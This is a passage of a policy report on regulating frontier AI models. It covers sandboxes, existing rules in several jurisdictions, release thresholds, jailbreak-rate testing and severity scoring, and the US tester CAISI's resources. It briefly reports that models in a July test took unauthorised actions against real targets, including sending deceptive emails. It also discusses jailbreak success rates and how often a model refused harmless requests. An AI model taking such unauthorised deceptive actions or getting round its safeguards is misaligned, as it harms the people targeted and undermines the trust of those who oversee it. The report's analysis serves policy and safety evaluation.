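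Ball compares the AI industry with the cryptocurrency industry, where, under the Biden administration, even committed libertarians came to prefer clear rules to unpredictable enforcement. He described the alternative to a formal order as "opaque and essentially lawless". Rozenshtein quotes that phrase to argue against people who cheered when Trump delayed the order in May. Without an order, officials would still get access to new models, but through back channels.

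These critics and supporters could probably agree on a law that limits officials to specified risks, makes them explain their decisions and gives developers a way to appeal. They would still disagree about whether a model should need approval before release. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* describes the order's cyber benchmark as a sturdy foundation for mandatory review, while Ball thinks security agencies are the wrong bodies to regulate the industry. Londoño considers FDA-style approval preferable in some ways to what happened in June, but still calls it "ultimately an undesirable approach".

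## Regulatory sandboxes and standing rules in other jurisdictions

Financial regulators can supervise new products through regulatory sandboxes, a lighter model than drug approval. In a sandbox, a firm tests a product under supervision for a limited time, with guidance and some relief from penalties or rules. Britain announced the first one in 2015, and more than 50 countries have since set up their own. Several governments are now trying sandboxes for AI.

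A sandbox makes sense only if there are rules to explain or relax. The European Union, China and some American states have standing rules for AI models. The US federal government has no standing rules on when a company may release a model.

### The British original

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, built its sandbox for "fintechs", companies that offer financial services through new technology. These companies often couldn't tell how existing rules applied to their products, and investors were wary of a business that might have to change its whole model to comply. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, describe four steps:

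1. The firm applies with a testing plan, including safeguards for customers.
2. The FCA selects products that are genuinely new, would benefit British consumers and need its help.
3. A case officer helps the firm design the test and get authorisation. The firm then tries the product on a limited set of customers for six months and reports regularly.
4. The firm submits a final report, leaves the sandbox and can apply for permanent authorisation.

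The FCA accepted 118 of 375 applicants into its sandbox in the first five rounds. One product gave employees an interest-free advance on their wages. Firms that wanted to take deposits or underwrite insurance couldn't enter, presumably because a failed test could cost their customers much more. The FCA didn't insure customers against losses from any of the products.

#### Did it help the firms?

Participants can't simply be compared with other start-ups, because the FCA picks firms that look promising. Cornelli and colleagues instead used the fact that firms entered in rounds. They compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later, using data on 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019. Leaving out some control variables, they estimated

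log(1 + *amount raised*) = *β* × *entered* + *firm effect* + *quarter effect* + *error*

*entered* is 0 before a firm joins the sandbox and 1 afterwards. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, and the quarter effect accounts for changes that affect all firms in the same quarter. *β* is the remaining change in funding after entry.

Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 on an average deal. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. The second result is easier to interpret because most firms raised nothing in most quarters. A comparison of 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar firms that never entered found almost the same increase in capital. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the similar firms.

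Small and young firms gained most, and much of the extra money came from foreign and first-time investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This suggests that the sandbox reassured investors who knew little about a firm and saved inexperienced founders some legal costs. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, also found benefits to non-participants.

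Cornelli and colleagues warn that firms don't enter the sandbox at random. A firm might apply just as its product is about to take off, when it would have raised more money anyway. The FCA doesn't name the firms it rejects, so nobody outside the agency can compare the firms it accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

For frontier AI, the larger problem is that the study measured funding, which doesn't show whether the sandbox caught harmful products. The study also came too early to measure the effect on consumers. Anthropic hardly needs a regulator's help to attract investors, but it does need to know what the government will demand. The British evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. Firms reported that authorisation was simpler and faster when a case officer helped them from the start.

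### Europe's AI sandboxes

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a company and the national authority agree on a plan, and the company can then develop, train and test its system, sometimes in real-world conditions, for a limited time before selling it.

A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith doesn't face administrative fines for breaking the Act during the test, but it remains liable for any damage to third parties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* It can later use its sandbox records as evidence that it complies.

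It is sensible to exempt companies in a sandbox from fines but keep them liable for harm. They have less reason to hide problems from their supervisor, and they still have to be careful because anyone they harm can sue. Critics think the liability will keep some developers away. They also doubt that small companies have the legal staff to use a sandbox, even though entry is free for them.

In May 2026 only one of the EU's 27 member states had a working sandbox, so there is little experience to judge by. The Omnibus moved the deadline for opening one from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies will have four months to use it before the first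 of those rules apply.

National sandboxes are for AI systems, which are finished products, and a frontier model is only one part of them. The Omnibus also lets the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. A chatbot from OpenAI or Anthropic could qualify. But the AI Office doesn't have to open this sandbox, and smaller companies would get priority. The law firm CMS expected it to start in 2028.

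The draft rules for running AI sandboxes also exclude systems already on the market, so officials would have to decide whether an existing chatbot counts as a new system when its developer gives it a new model.

The EU is also promoting sandboxes outside AI. In September the European Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation on common principles for them. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states have now agreed on the principles, The Brussels Times reports in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements and call for procedures to stop tests that could cause harm. European sandboxes can therefore also waive rules, but the AI Act's version mainly protects companies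 from fines while they learn to comply.

*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues that the AI Act creates a space for perpetual experimentation, which makes the regulatory environment less stable. That is a drawback for companies that want predictable rules.

### Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced a very different kind of sandbox in September 2025. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* presents it as a way to free developers from "outdated or inflexible federal rules".

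The U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a temporary waiver of specific federal rules. The company would have to describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. The agency responsible for each rule would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. An agency that refused would have to explain its decision and why a partial waiver wouldn't work.

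The company could then appeal to the director of the White House office, who could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. It would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and tell consumers that the product was a test.

*Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) points out that the programme couldn't waive statutes or state laws, or take away consumers' existing rights to sue. But it could suspend almost any agency regulation, including one that Congress ordered the agency to write. Business groups have already suggested targets, such as the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, which is difficult with some AI models because they are so hard to interpret.

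Some old rules don't suit new technology. Transport regulations, for example, often assume a human driver. Kraus notes that self-driving cars arguably need new standards, and that the bill doesn't favour amending a rule over repealing it. Each year the White House office would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal, and Congress could act on it by simple majority in both houses.

The appeal process is also lopsided, because the White House office could propose a waiver, appeal if an agency refused, and then rule on its own appeal. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

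| | UK fintech sandbox | EU AI Act sandbox | SANDBOX Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Help new products win authorisation | Help AI systems comply before sale | Let companies operate without certain federal rules |
| Relief | Guidance and a limited trial | No fines for following guidance in good faith | No enforcement of the waived rules |
| Length | Six months | Limited time, under an agreed plan | Two years, renewable up to ten |
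| Afterwards | Final report; firm can seek permanent authorisation | Records help to prove compliance | Company must comply, unless Congress has changed the rule |

The bill nonetheless contains much of the procedure that was missing when the government restricted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It provides for published criteria, with public comment before they become final, and for deadlines, written reasons, an appeal, court review and annual reports to Congress. But these procedures all serve companies that want an exemption. If an agency missed its deadline, the White House office would presume that it had no objection, so a safety rule could be waived for a company because an overworked agency answered late.

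A waiver would do little for a frontier developer, because no general federal rule stops it from releasing a model. It would also take too long. Fable 5 was back online after 18 days, while the bill allows 149 days for a waiver without an extension or an appeal: 14 to forward the application, 90 for the agency to decide and 45 to provide the written agreement.

AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the bill as a proposal in February 2026. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse unless the current Congress passes it.

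### The rules that already exist

#### The European Union

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market wherever their developers are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Article 55 sets the most demanding duties, which apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category, and Anthropic proposes the same figure for the United States. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

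These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaking them a year later. A developer doesn't need approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can later require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail on the European Union's rules. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework and, normally, to send the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time they release it. Under the European Union's amending law, such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a signatory complies. Signing therefore gives a developer a good idea of what officials expect, but doesn't guarantee that they will find it compliant.

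It's too early to know how strictly the Commission will enforce the duties. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on the first test in October. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

Which rules apply also depends on where a company launches. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's preview to the United States, and Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 to American organisations. A developer can probably delay most of its European duties for a model by launching it elsewhere first, so European regulators may learn least about a model in its first weeks, when it is furthest ahead of its rivals.

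#### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law. Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes any role outside evaluators played. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

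California's law doesn't prescribe any tests or set a maximum level of risk for models. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), describes the approach as letting companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The evidence should then help lawmakers write better rules. The report also lists basic questions California still has to settle, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

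New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated with legislators follows California's disclosure approach instead, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a similar law.

Under laws like these, a developer knows what it has to publish, but not whether officials will consider its model safe enough. Anthropic could have written an excellent report on Fable 5 in June and still received the Commerce Department's order.

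#### China

China comes closest to requiring approval. Its 2023 Interim Measures cover generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to Carvao, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The James Madison Institute noted that the filing works as a licence in practice.

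China has shown that a government can write a test for AI and apply it to many products before launch. Technical guidance from 2024 sets pass marks, such as requiring that at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of test questions be acceptable. But most of the guidance is about what a model says, including whether it contradicts "core socialist values". Officials can mark an answer to a political question much more easily than they can judge whether a model could break into a defended network. Carvao notes that China's review mixes safety with industrial strategy and political control.

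The Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can use a powerful model internally without filing it.

| | Testing | Disclosure | Approval before release | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | Required for models with systemic risk | Mainly to regulators and companies that build on the model | No, but the Commission can restrict a model later | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
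| California | No prescribed tests | Public safety framework and model reports | No | Model report due by release; in force since January 2026 |
| New York | No prescribed tests | Public safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No | From January 2027 |
| China | Security assessment | Filing with the regulator | Yes, in practice | Before public launch; since August 2023 |

### What a sandbox for frontier models could borrow

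A frontier developer might benefit from a permanent, supervised testing stage in which it learns, before release, what the government requires and what will follow from each test result. This could be called a compliance sandbox, although the term has no settled legal meaning.

Europe's protection for companies that act in good faith is probably the most valuable feature to copy. A developer that shows American testers a weakness today may give the government a reason to restrict its model. Developers would find it easier to be candid if officials couldn't punish them for a flaw they had disclosed and were fixing on the agreed schedule. Officials could still hold the model back until the fix worked.

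The written plan would also work well for AI testing. If the developer and the testers agreed at the start on the tests, safeguards and deadlines, another official couldn't easily add a demand in the last week. A case officer would give the company a single contact, which the federal framework lacks, but that officer shouldn't also make the final decision. AI testers would work repeatedly with the same few companies and might become too sympathetic to them, whereas the FCA's staff dealt with about 25 new firms in each round.

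An exit report could be more useful to an AI company than it is to a fintech. In Britain, a fintech uses its time in the sandbox to prepare for permanent authorisation. The United States has no such authorisation for AI models, so an exit report there would be most useful as protection from improvised orders. For instance, Congress could stop agencies from restricting a model because of a risk already examined and accepted in the report, unless they had new evidence. Amazon's jailbreak might well have counted as new evidence in June, but officials would have had to show that it gave users abilities the testers hadn't already considered.

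This protection would have to come from Congress, because developers couldn't enforce a promise in an executive order.

Other features of a sandbox would not transfer to frontier AI. The FCA could choose its participants and turn away more than two-thirds of applicants, but a frontier sandbox that did this would leave some of the most capable models untested. A six-month testing period would also be far too long given how quickly models were released last summer.

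The small number of firms would make it hard to learn whether the sandbox worked. Cornelli and colleagues needed dozens of firms that entered at different times, far more than there are leading AI labs. It would also be hard to publish lessons without revealing whose model they came from.

Of the features of a regulatory sandbox, the limit on who can be a customer fits frontier AI worst. When a wage-advance app fails during its trial, most of the losses fall on the company and the people who signed up, but a customer testing a frontier model could use it to attack a hospital's network and harm people who never agreed to take part.

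Limiting the trial to trustworthy customers, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, reduces this danger but also makes the trial less informative. A fintech's test customers are much like its later ones, but a group of banks and software companies won't show what criminals would do with a model. Expert testers therefore have to play the attackers in a closed environment before any customer gets access. Much of a frontier sandbox would look like the tests that CAISI and the British institute already run, with a customer trial only after the model had passed them.

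## Can a release standard be written down and published?

A supervised testing stage helps a developer only if someone can explain in advance what its model has to do to pass. Ball doubted in June that even the administration knew this. A release standard is hard to write partly because it needs two thresholds, one for which models need a review and one for which test results allow a model to go on sale. Lawmakers could write a workable version of the first now. The second is much harder, although the Fable 5 dispute suggests how to write some of it.

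### Which models need a review

Most proposals base this threshold on computing power, which developers usually estimate as

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

*C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to adjust it. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, *N* includes only those.

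Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This model would exceed the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act and in Anthropic's proposal, but not the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. Anyone who knows the two inputs can check this.

A published number is also easy to avoid. If the developer trained the same model on 8 trillion tokens, it would use 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and escape review with a model that was probably almost as good.

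Computing power is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, as OpenAI's o1-mini showed. Developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, and one model can be much better at hacking than another trained with the same computing power because their developers chose different training data.

A capability benchmark more directly measures the ability that worries officials. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on an openly released Chinese model, shows what a public benchmark could look like. CAISI combines many tests into a single scale. Each additional 400 points on it multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher solves it about 91% of the time. A law could set its threshold on such a scale.

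However, the result depends on which tests go into the scale. CAISI's results on two hacking benchmarks show how slippery June's "Mythos-like" standard was:

| Score (%) | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building exploits for known browser flaws | 57 | 41 | 38 | 21 |
| Capture-the-flag problems | 66 | 71 | 48 | 39 |

Mythos Preview is far ahead on the first benchmark. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher on the second, though the difference is small enough to be chance. An official who used only the second benchmark would have to call GPT-5.5 "Mythos-like", even though it was already on public sale.

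The NSA's classified benchmark may handle this well, but outsiders can't check. Small choices in how testers set up a model can also change its score. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that its developer recommended. CAISI published that detail, so anyone who thinks the set-up was unfair can object. If the NSA made a similar choice with a model close to the secret threshold, the developer might never find out why the model had crossed it.

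The outside assessors that the Federation of American Scientists proposes could catch such mistakes without publishing the benchmark. But a developer would still have to plan its release without knowing the threshold.

Smaller companies have the most trouble planning. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that in August, companies that work with open models didn't know whether they could submit them for review. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that looked "government-approved". Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the framework.

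If lawmakers used computing power only as a screen, as De Mooy suggests, and followed it with a short capability test, the computing threshold could be crude, because a harmless model above it would face only a few days of testing. Lawmakers should set the threshold fairly low, since a dangerous model that falls below it might not be tested.

### What result permits release

A mistake about release can do much more harm. The Fable 5 dispute was largely about one possible standard, which is how much a model adds to what attackers can already do.

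Anthropic tested whether older and weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. It found that many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one vulnerability. All eight models that Anthropic names could do this too, even Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

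If this is right, taking Fable 5 offline did little to keep those particular results from attackers. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and hasn't explained how much help it gave the weaker models. It's much easier to find a flaw if someone has already pointed to the right piece of code.

An outside expert partly supports Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, said the researchers had found the vulnerabilities by asking questions an ordinary defender would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she may not have seen any other evidence the government had. But Fox Business's sources described a far more serious workaround.

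Officials could have used a written standard to decide what to test, though not to determine in advance which side was right. Under a rule about added capability, they would have given the older models the same tasks, with the same amount of help, before restricting the new one.

According to Anthropic, CAISI considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but that isn't a standard, because outsiders don't know how strong safeguards must be for a model to be released.

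CAISI can be much more precise. For its GLM-5.2 report, it measured how often models complied with 30 malicious hacking requests, both with and without a public jailbreak. It also gave models ten exploit-building tasks and counted the messages before they refused or a safeguard blocked them. GLM-5.2 never refused. Comparable figures for Fable 5 would have given the Commerce Department and Anthropic specific results to argue about.

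A rule about added capability has its own serious weakness, because small increases can add up. Suppose five models in a row each give attackers 10% more help than the one before. Each might pass because it adds so little, but the fifth gives attackers 61% more help than they had at the start. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring developers to compare every model with what was available on a fixed date, and by setting an absolute limit for the most dangerous abilities.

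But they would have to update the fixed date as open models catch up. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking in June as Opus 4.6 had been in February.

A standard about misuse would also miss some risks. Nolan reports that in tests in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. The British institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, but its researchers still don't fully understand why the models acted against real targets. That would make it hard to write a pass mark for this behaviour.

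### Scoring the Amazon report

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, assessors score it zero on the first criterion and stop there. The table applies the criteria to the two conflicting accounts of the Amazon report. The ratings are illustrative, and the last three in the middle column wouldn't count because the first is zero.

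| Criterion | If Anthropic is right | If Fox Business's sources are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Zero, because weaker models can do the same | Four, the maximum, because it unlocks expert-level hacking |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it help with? | Low, with several flaws found but only one exploit | High, because it unlocks all of the model's hacking skills |
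| Ease of weaponisation: how much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | Medium, with simple prompts but mostly no finished attack | High, if the prompts are equally simple |
| Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get the technique? | Unclear | High, because six companies reportedly found it |
| Result | CJS-0 | At or near CJS-4 |

The draft gives conflicting instructions for scoring discoverability. A technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, but zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Both instructions could apply here, because Anthropic told officials that the technique was relatively simple, and Amazon was a trusted partner. The draft needs a rule for simple techniques that only trusted people are known to have found.

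The two accounts are at opposite ends of the scale mainly because they differ on capability gain, which testers can measure. This is the best thing about the draft, because it turns a dispute about how worried to be into a test of what weaker models can do.

A jailbreak's score on the scale can also change over time. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can already find the flaw.

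Governments shouldn't adopt the draft as it stands. Anthropic helped write a scale that would judge its own products, and it benefits from the rule that ends the scoring at zero. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the scores understate the risk, but they can never lower it. Some discretion is useful for handling surprises, but unless officials had to give reasons, they could use it to justify almost any restriction.

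The scale also doesn't determine when a government should take a model offline. Lawmakers would have to decide that separately, for example by allowing an emergency suspension only at CJS-4 and giving developers two weeks to fix a CJS-1.

### How much failure is acceptable?

If Anthropic is right that no model can fully resist jailbreaks, a standard that requires complete resistance would block every capable model. A workable standard has to accept some failures, and the available measurements show that it is hard to decide how many.

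The largest published test of Fable 5 is in Franco (2026), *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. It first appeared in June, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The sample was 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The figures below come from 15,652 automated attempts against each of the three models, using the same requests.

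| Model | Successful jailbreaks, all categories | Successful jailbreaks, cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.76% | 9.24% |
| Fable 5 | 2.72% | 0.28% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.19% | 1.17% |

Fable 5's cybersecurity result, four successes in about 1,450 attempts, supports Anthropic's claim that the model's safeguards were unusually strong. Sampling error alone means the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 0.7%.

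Fable 5.1 did worse overall than its predecessor, Fable 5. Franco used a newer model to attack it, which may explain some of the difference. Still, it would be unwise to clear a new version just because the previous one passed.

These percentages would be difficult to turn into a pass mark. Five other AI models judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and Franco counted a jailbreak if at least four agreed that it had. By that rule, Fable 5's overall failure rate was 2.72%. It would have been 4.45% if the rule had required one vote and 0.82% if it had required all five. Under a law that required a rate below 1%, the same model could pass or fail depending on how testers counted the votes.

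A model can also score well on a simple failure rate by refusing to answer. Fable 5 gave no answer to about 44% of the prompts, which made it safer in the test, but a model that refuses too often is less useful to people with legitimate questions. A standard should therefore also measure how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

Even a very low failure rate may not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

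1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Fable 5's rate of 0.28%, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of success after 250 attempts and a 94% chance after 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer that monitors its users might ban an attacker long before the thousandth. But software can easily make a thousand attempts, so a standard should also test how quickly the developer notices and responds.

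Showing that failures are extremely rare takes a lot of testing. If testers make *n* independent attack attempts and none succeeds, they can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 attempts without a success. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack they had tried.

A limit based on what a jailbreak unlocks makes more sense. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock behaviour that is probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones and from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. A standard could tolerate minor jailbreaks, set deadlines for fixing narrow harmful ones, and prohibit release until the developer has fixed every universal one that testers know of. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable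 5.

This would still leave reviewers to judge borderline cases. It would also be a much weaker safeguard against biological weapons, where a single narrow failure might be catastrophic. For that risk, lawmakers might reasonably require the developer to remove the dangerous knowledge from the public model or restrict who can use it.

### Secrecy or publication?

CAISI's GLM-5.2 results give some support to the best argument for secrecy, which is that developers can train a model on a known test. On a public test of software engineering, the model scored 75%, six points behind GPT-5.5. On a private test that CAISI wrote, it scored 42%, 36 points behind. The private test involved different and harder work, so the wider gap may not mean that GLM-5.2's developer trained on the public questions. But officials who relied only on the public test would have thought the two models were much closer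 than they may be.

Testers can keep the questions secret and still publish the pass mark. In July, NIST launched a platform that grades models on data the agency keeps private, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

A published standard can describe what the safeguards must block without revealing how to get past them, so working jailbreaks can still be kept secret from criminals. Anthropic has published a detailed list of this kind. Fable 5 should block ransomware and attacks on power systems, for example, but let users debug code and install security patches. The list hardly helps attackers, since it only shows which requests the model is supposed to refuse.

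Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes a request for the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority for the reviews. Publishing the names and the legal authority would not help anyone cheat on a test.

Outside checking also needs published results, which have become scarce. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Later that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released the senator's letter about the halt and argued that CAISI's research helps American companies build better models and benchmarks.

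The pause wasn't complete, since CAISI released its GLM-5.2 report during it. The report is dated 8 July but includes a share value from 17 July, so it probably came out later than its date suggests. On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna was still asking the Commerce Department why CAISI couldn't publish its assessments. Khanna (2026) also complained that the centre had refused to release findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

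The original order to CAISI isn't public, so its exact terms are unknown. Later evidence makes it likely that the halt was real and that officials allowed at least one exception, for a report on a foreign model. A published report on CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards could have helped outsiders judge whether the June order was justified.

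## Can reviewers be fast and competent enough?

Even with a good written standard, someone has to test each model against it, often within a few weeks. CAISI, the US government's main civilian tester, has had about $15 million a year and probably around 30 people.

### Money and staff

The $15 million figure may be out of date. Congress gave CAISI only $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The rest came from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, and agencies are operating under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually hold spending at the previous year's level, so unless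 someone replaced the loan, CAISI now has a third less money than in June.

Almost everyone who has proposed a budget for CAISI thinks it needs more money. The most detailed estimate is from Weinbaum and Tellis of IFP, a Washington think tank, who priced the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gave to CAISI.

| Yearly budget | Proposed by | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | House bill H.R. 9363 | The most that House budget rules allowed |
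| $26 million | IFP | Basic tests and standards only |
| $27 million | White House request for fiscal 2027 | Prepared before Anthropic released Mythos Preview |
| $84 million | IFP | All of CAISI's tasks under the Action Plan |
| $100 million | Representative Obernolte; Sexton | A rough estimate of the eventual need |

H.R. 9363, which would also write CAISI into law, passed the House science committee unanimously in June. Obernolte offered an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million but withdrew it, telling colleagues that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

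Even if the bill became law, CAISI would need an appropriations act to get the money, and Congress doesn't appear to have passed one that raises CAISI's budget. McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators published their drafts for fiscal 2027 on 12 November. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $1.1 billion for NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but no separate figure for CAISI.

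The administration doesn't have to wait for Congress, though. Weinbaum and Tellis estimate that NIST's leaders can reallocate roughly 70% of the agency's main research account, which totals about $1.1 billion. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible portion. Other NIST laboratories would lose the money, but a government that considers these models a national security emergency could move it.

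Hiring is harder. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee in July that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for "tours of duty". IFP's budget assumes that a technical employee earns $195,200 and costs about $350,000 with overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power.

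CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The administration removed one director after four days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director of CAISI, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. CAISI has a staff of about 30, so losing three senior people could delay several reviews at once.

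### The British comparison

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has £66 million a year, according to AISI, and priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. Its annual funding is almost six times CAISI's $15 million, or more than eight times the $10 million appropriation. Transformer reports that AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put AISI's workforce at roughly 100 in May, and the estimate of about 30 for CAISI comes from combining these two figures. Weinbaum and Tellis calculate that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as Britain does.

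The extra money seems to buy deeper testing more than a larger number of tests. AISI tested over 30 systems in its first two years, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, 21 months after its first agreements with developers. But Transformer reports that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may report its findings in confidence, and Transformer also writes that many people think CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington. Still, the difference suggests that counting evaluations is a poor way to judge a tester.

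### How many models would be under review at once?

A standard result from queueing theory, called Little's law, gives the average number of reviews under way:

*L* = *λ* × *W*

*λ* is the number of models that arrive each week, and *W* is the number of weeks each review takes. If five developers each release a model every six weeks, *λ* is 5/6, or about 0.83 models a week. If each review takes 30 days, *W* is about 4.3 weeks, and on average *λW*, or about 3.6, reviews are under way at once. Each developer then has a model in review for 30 of every 42 days.

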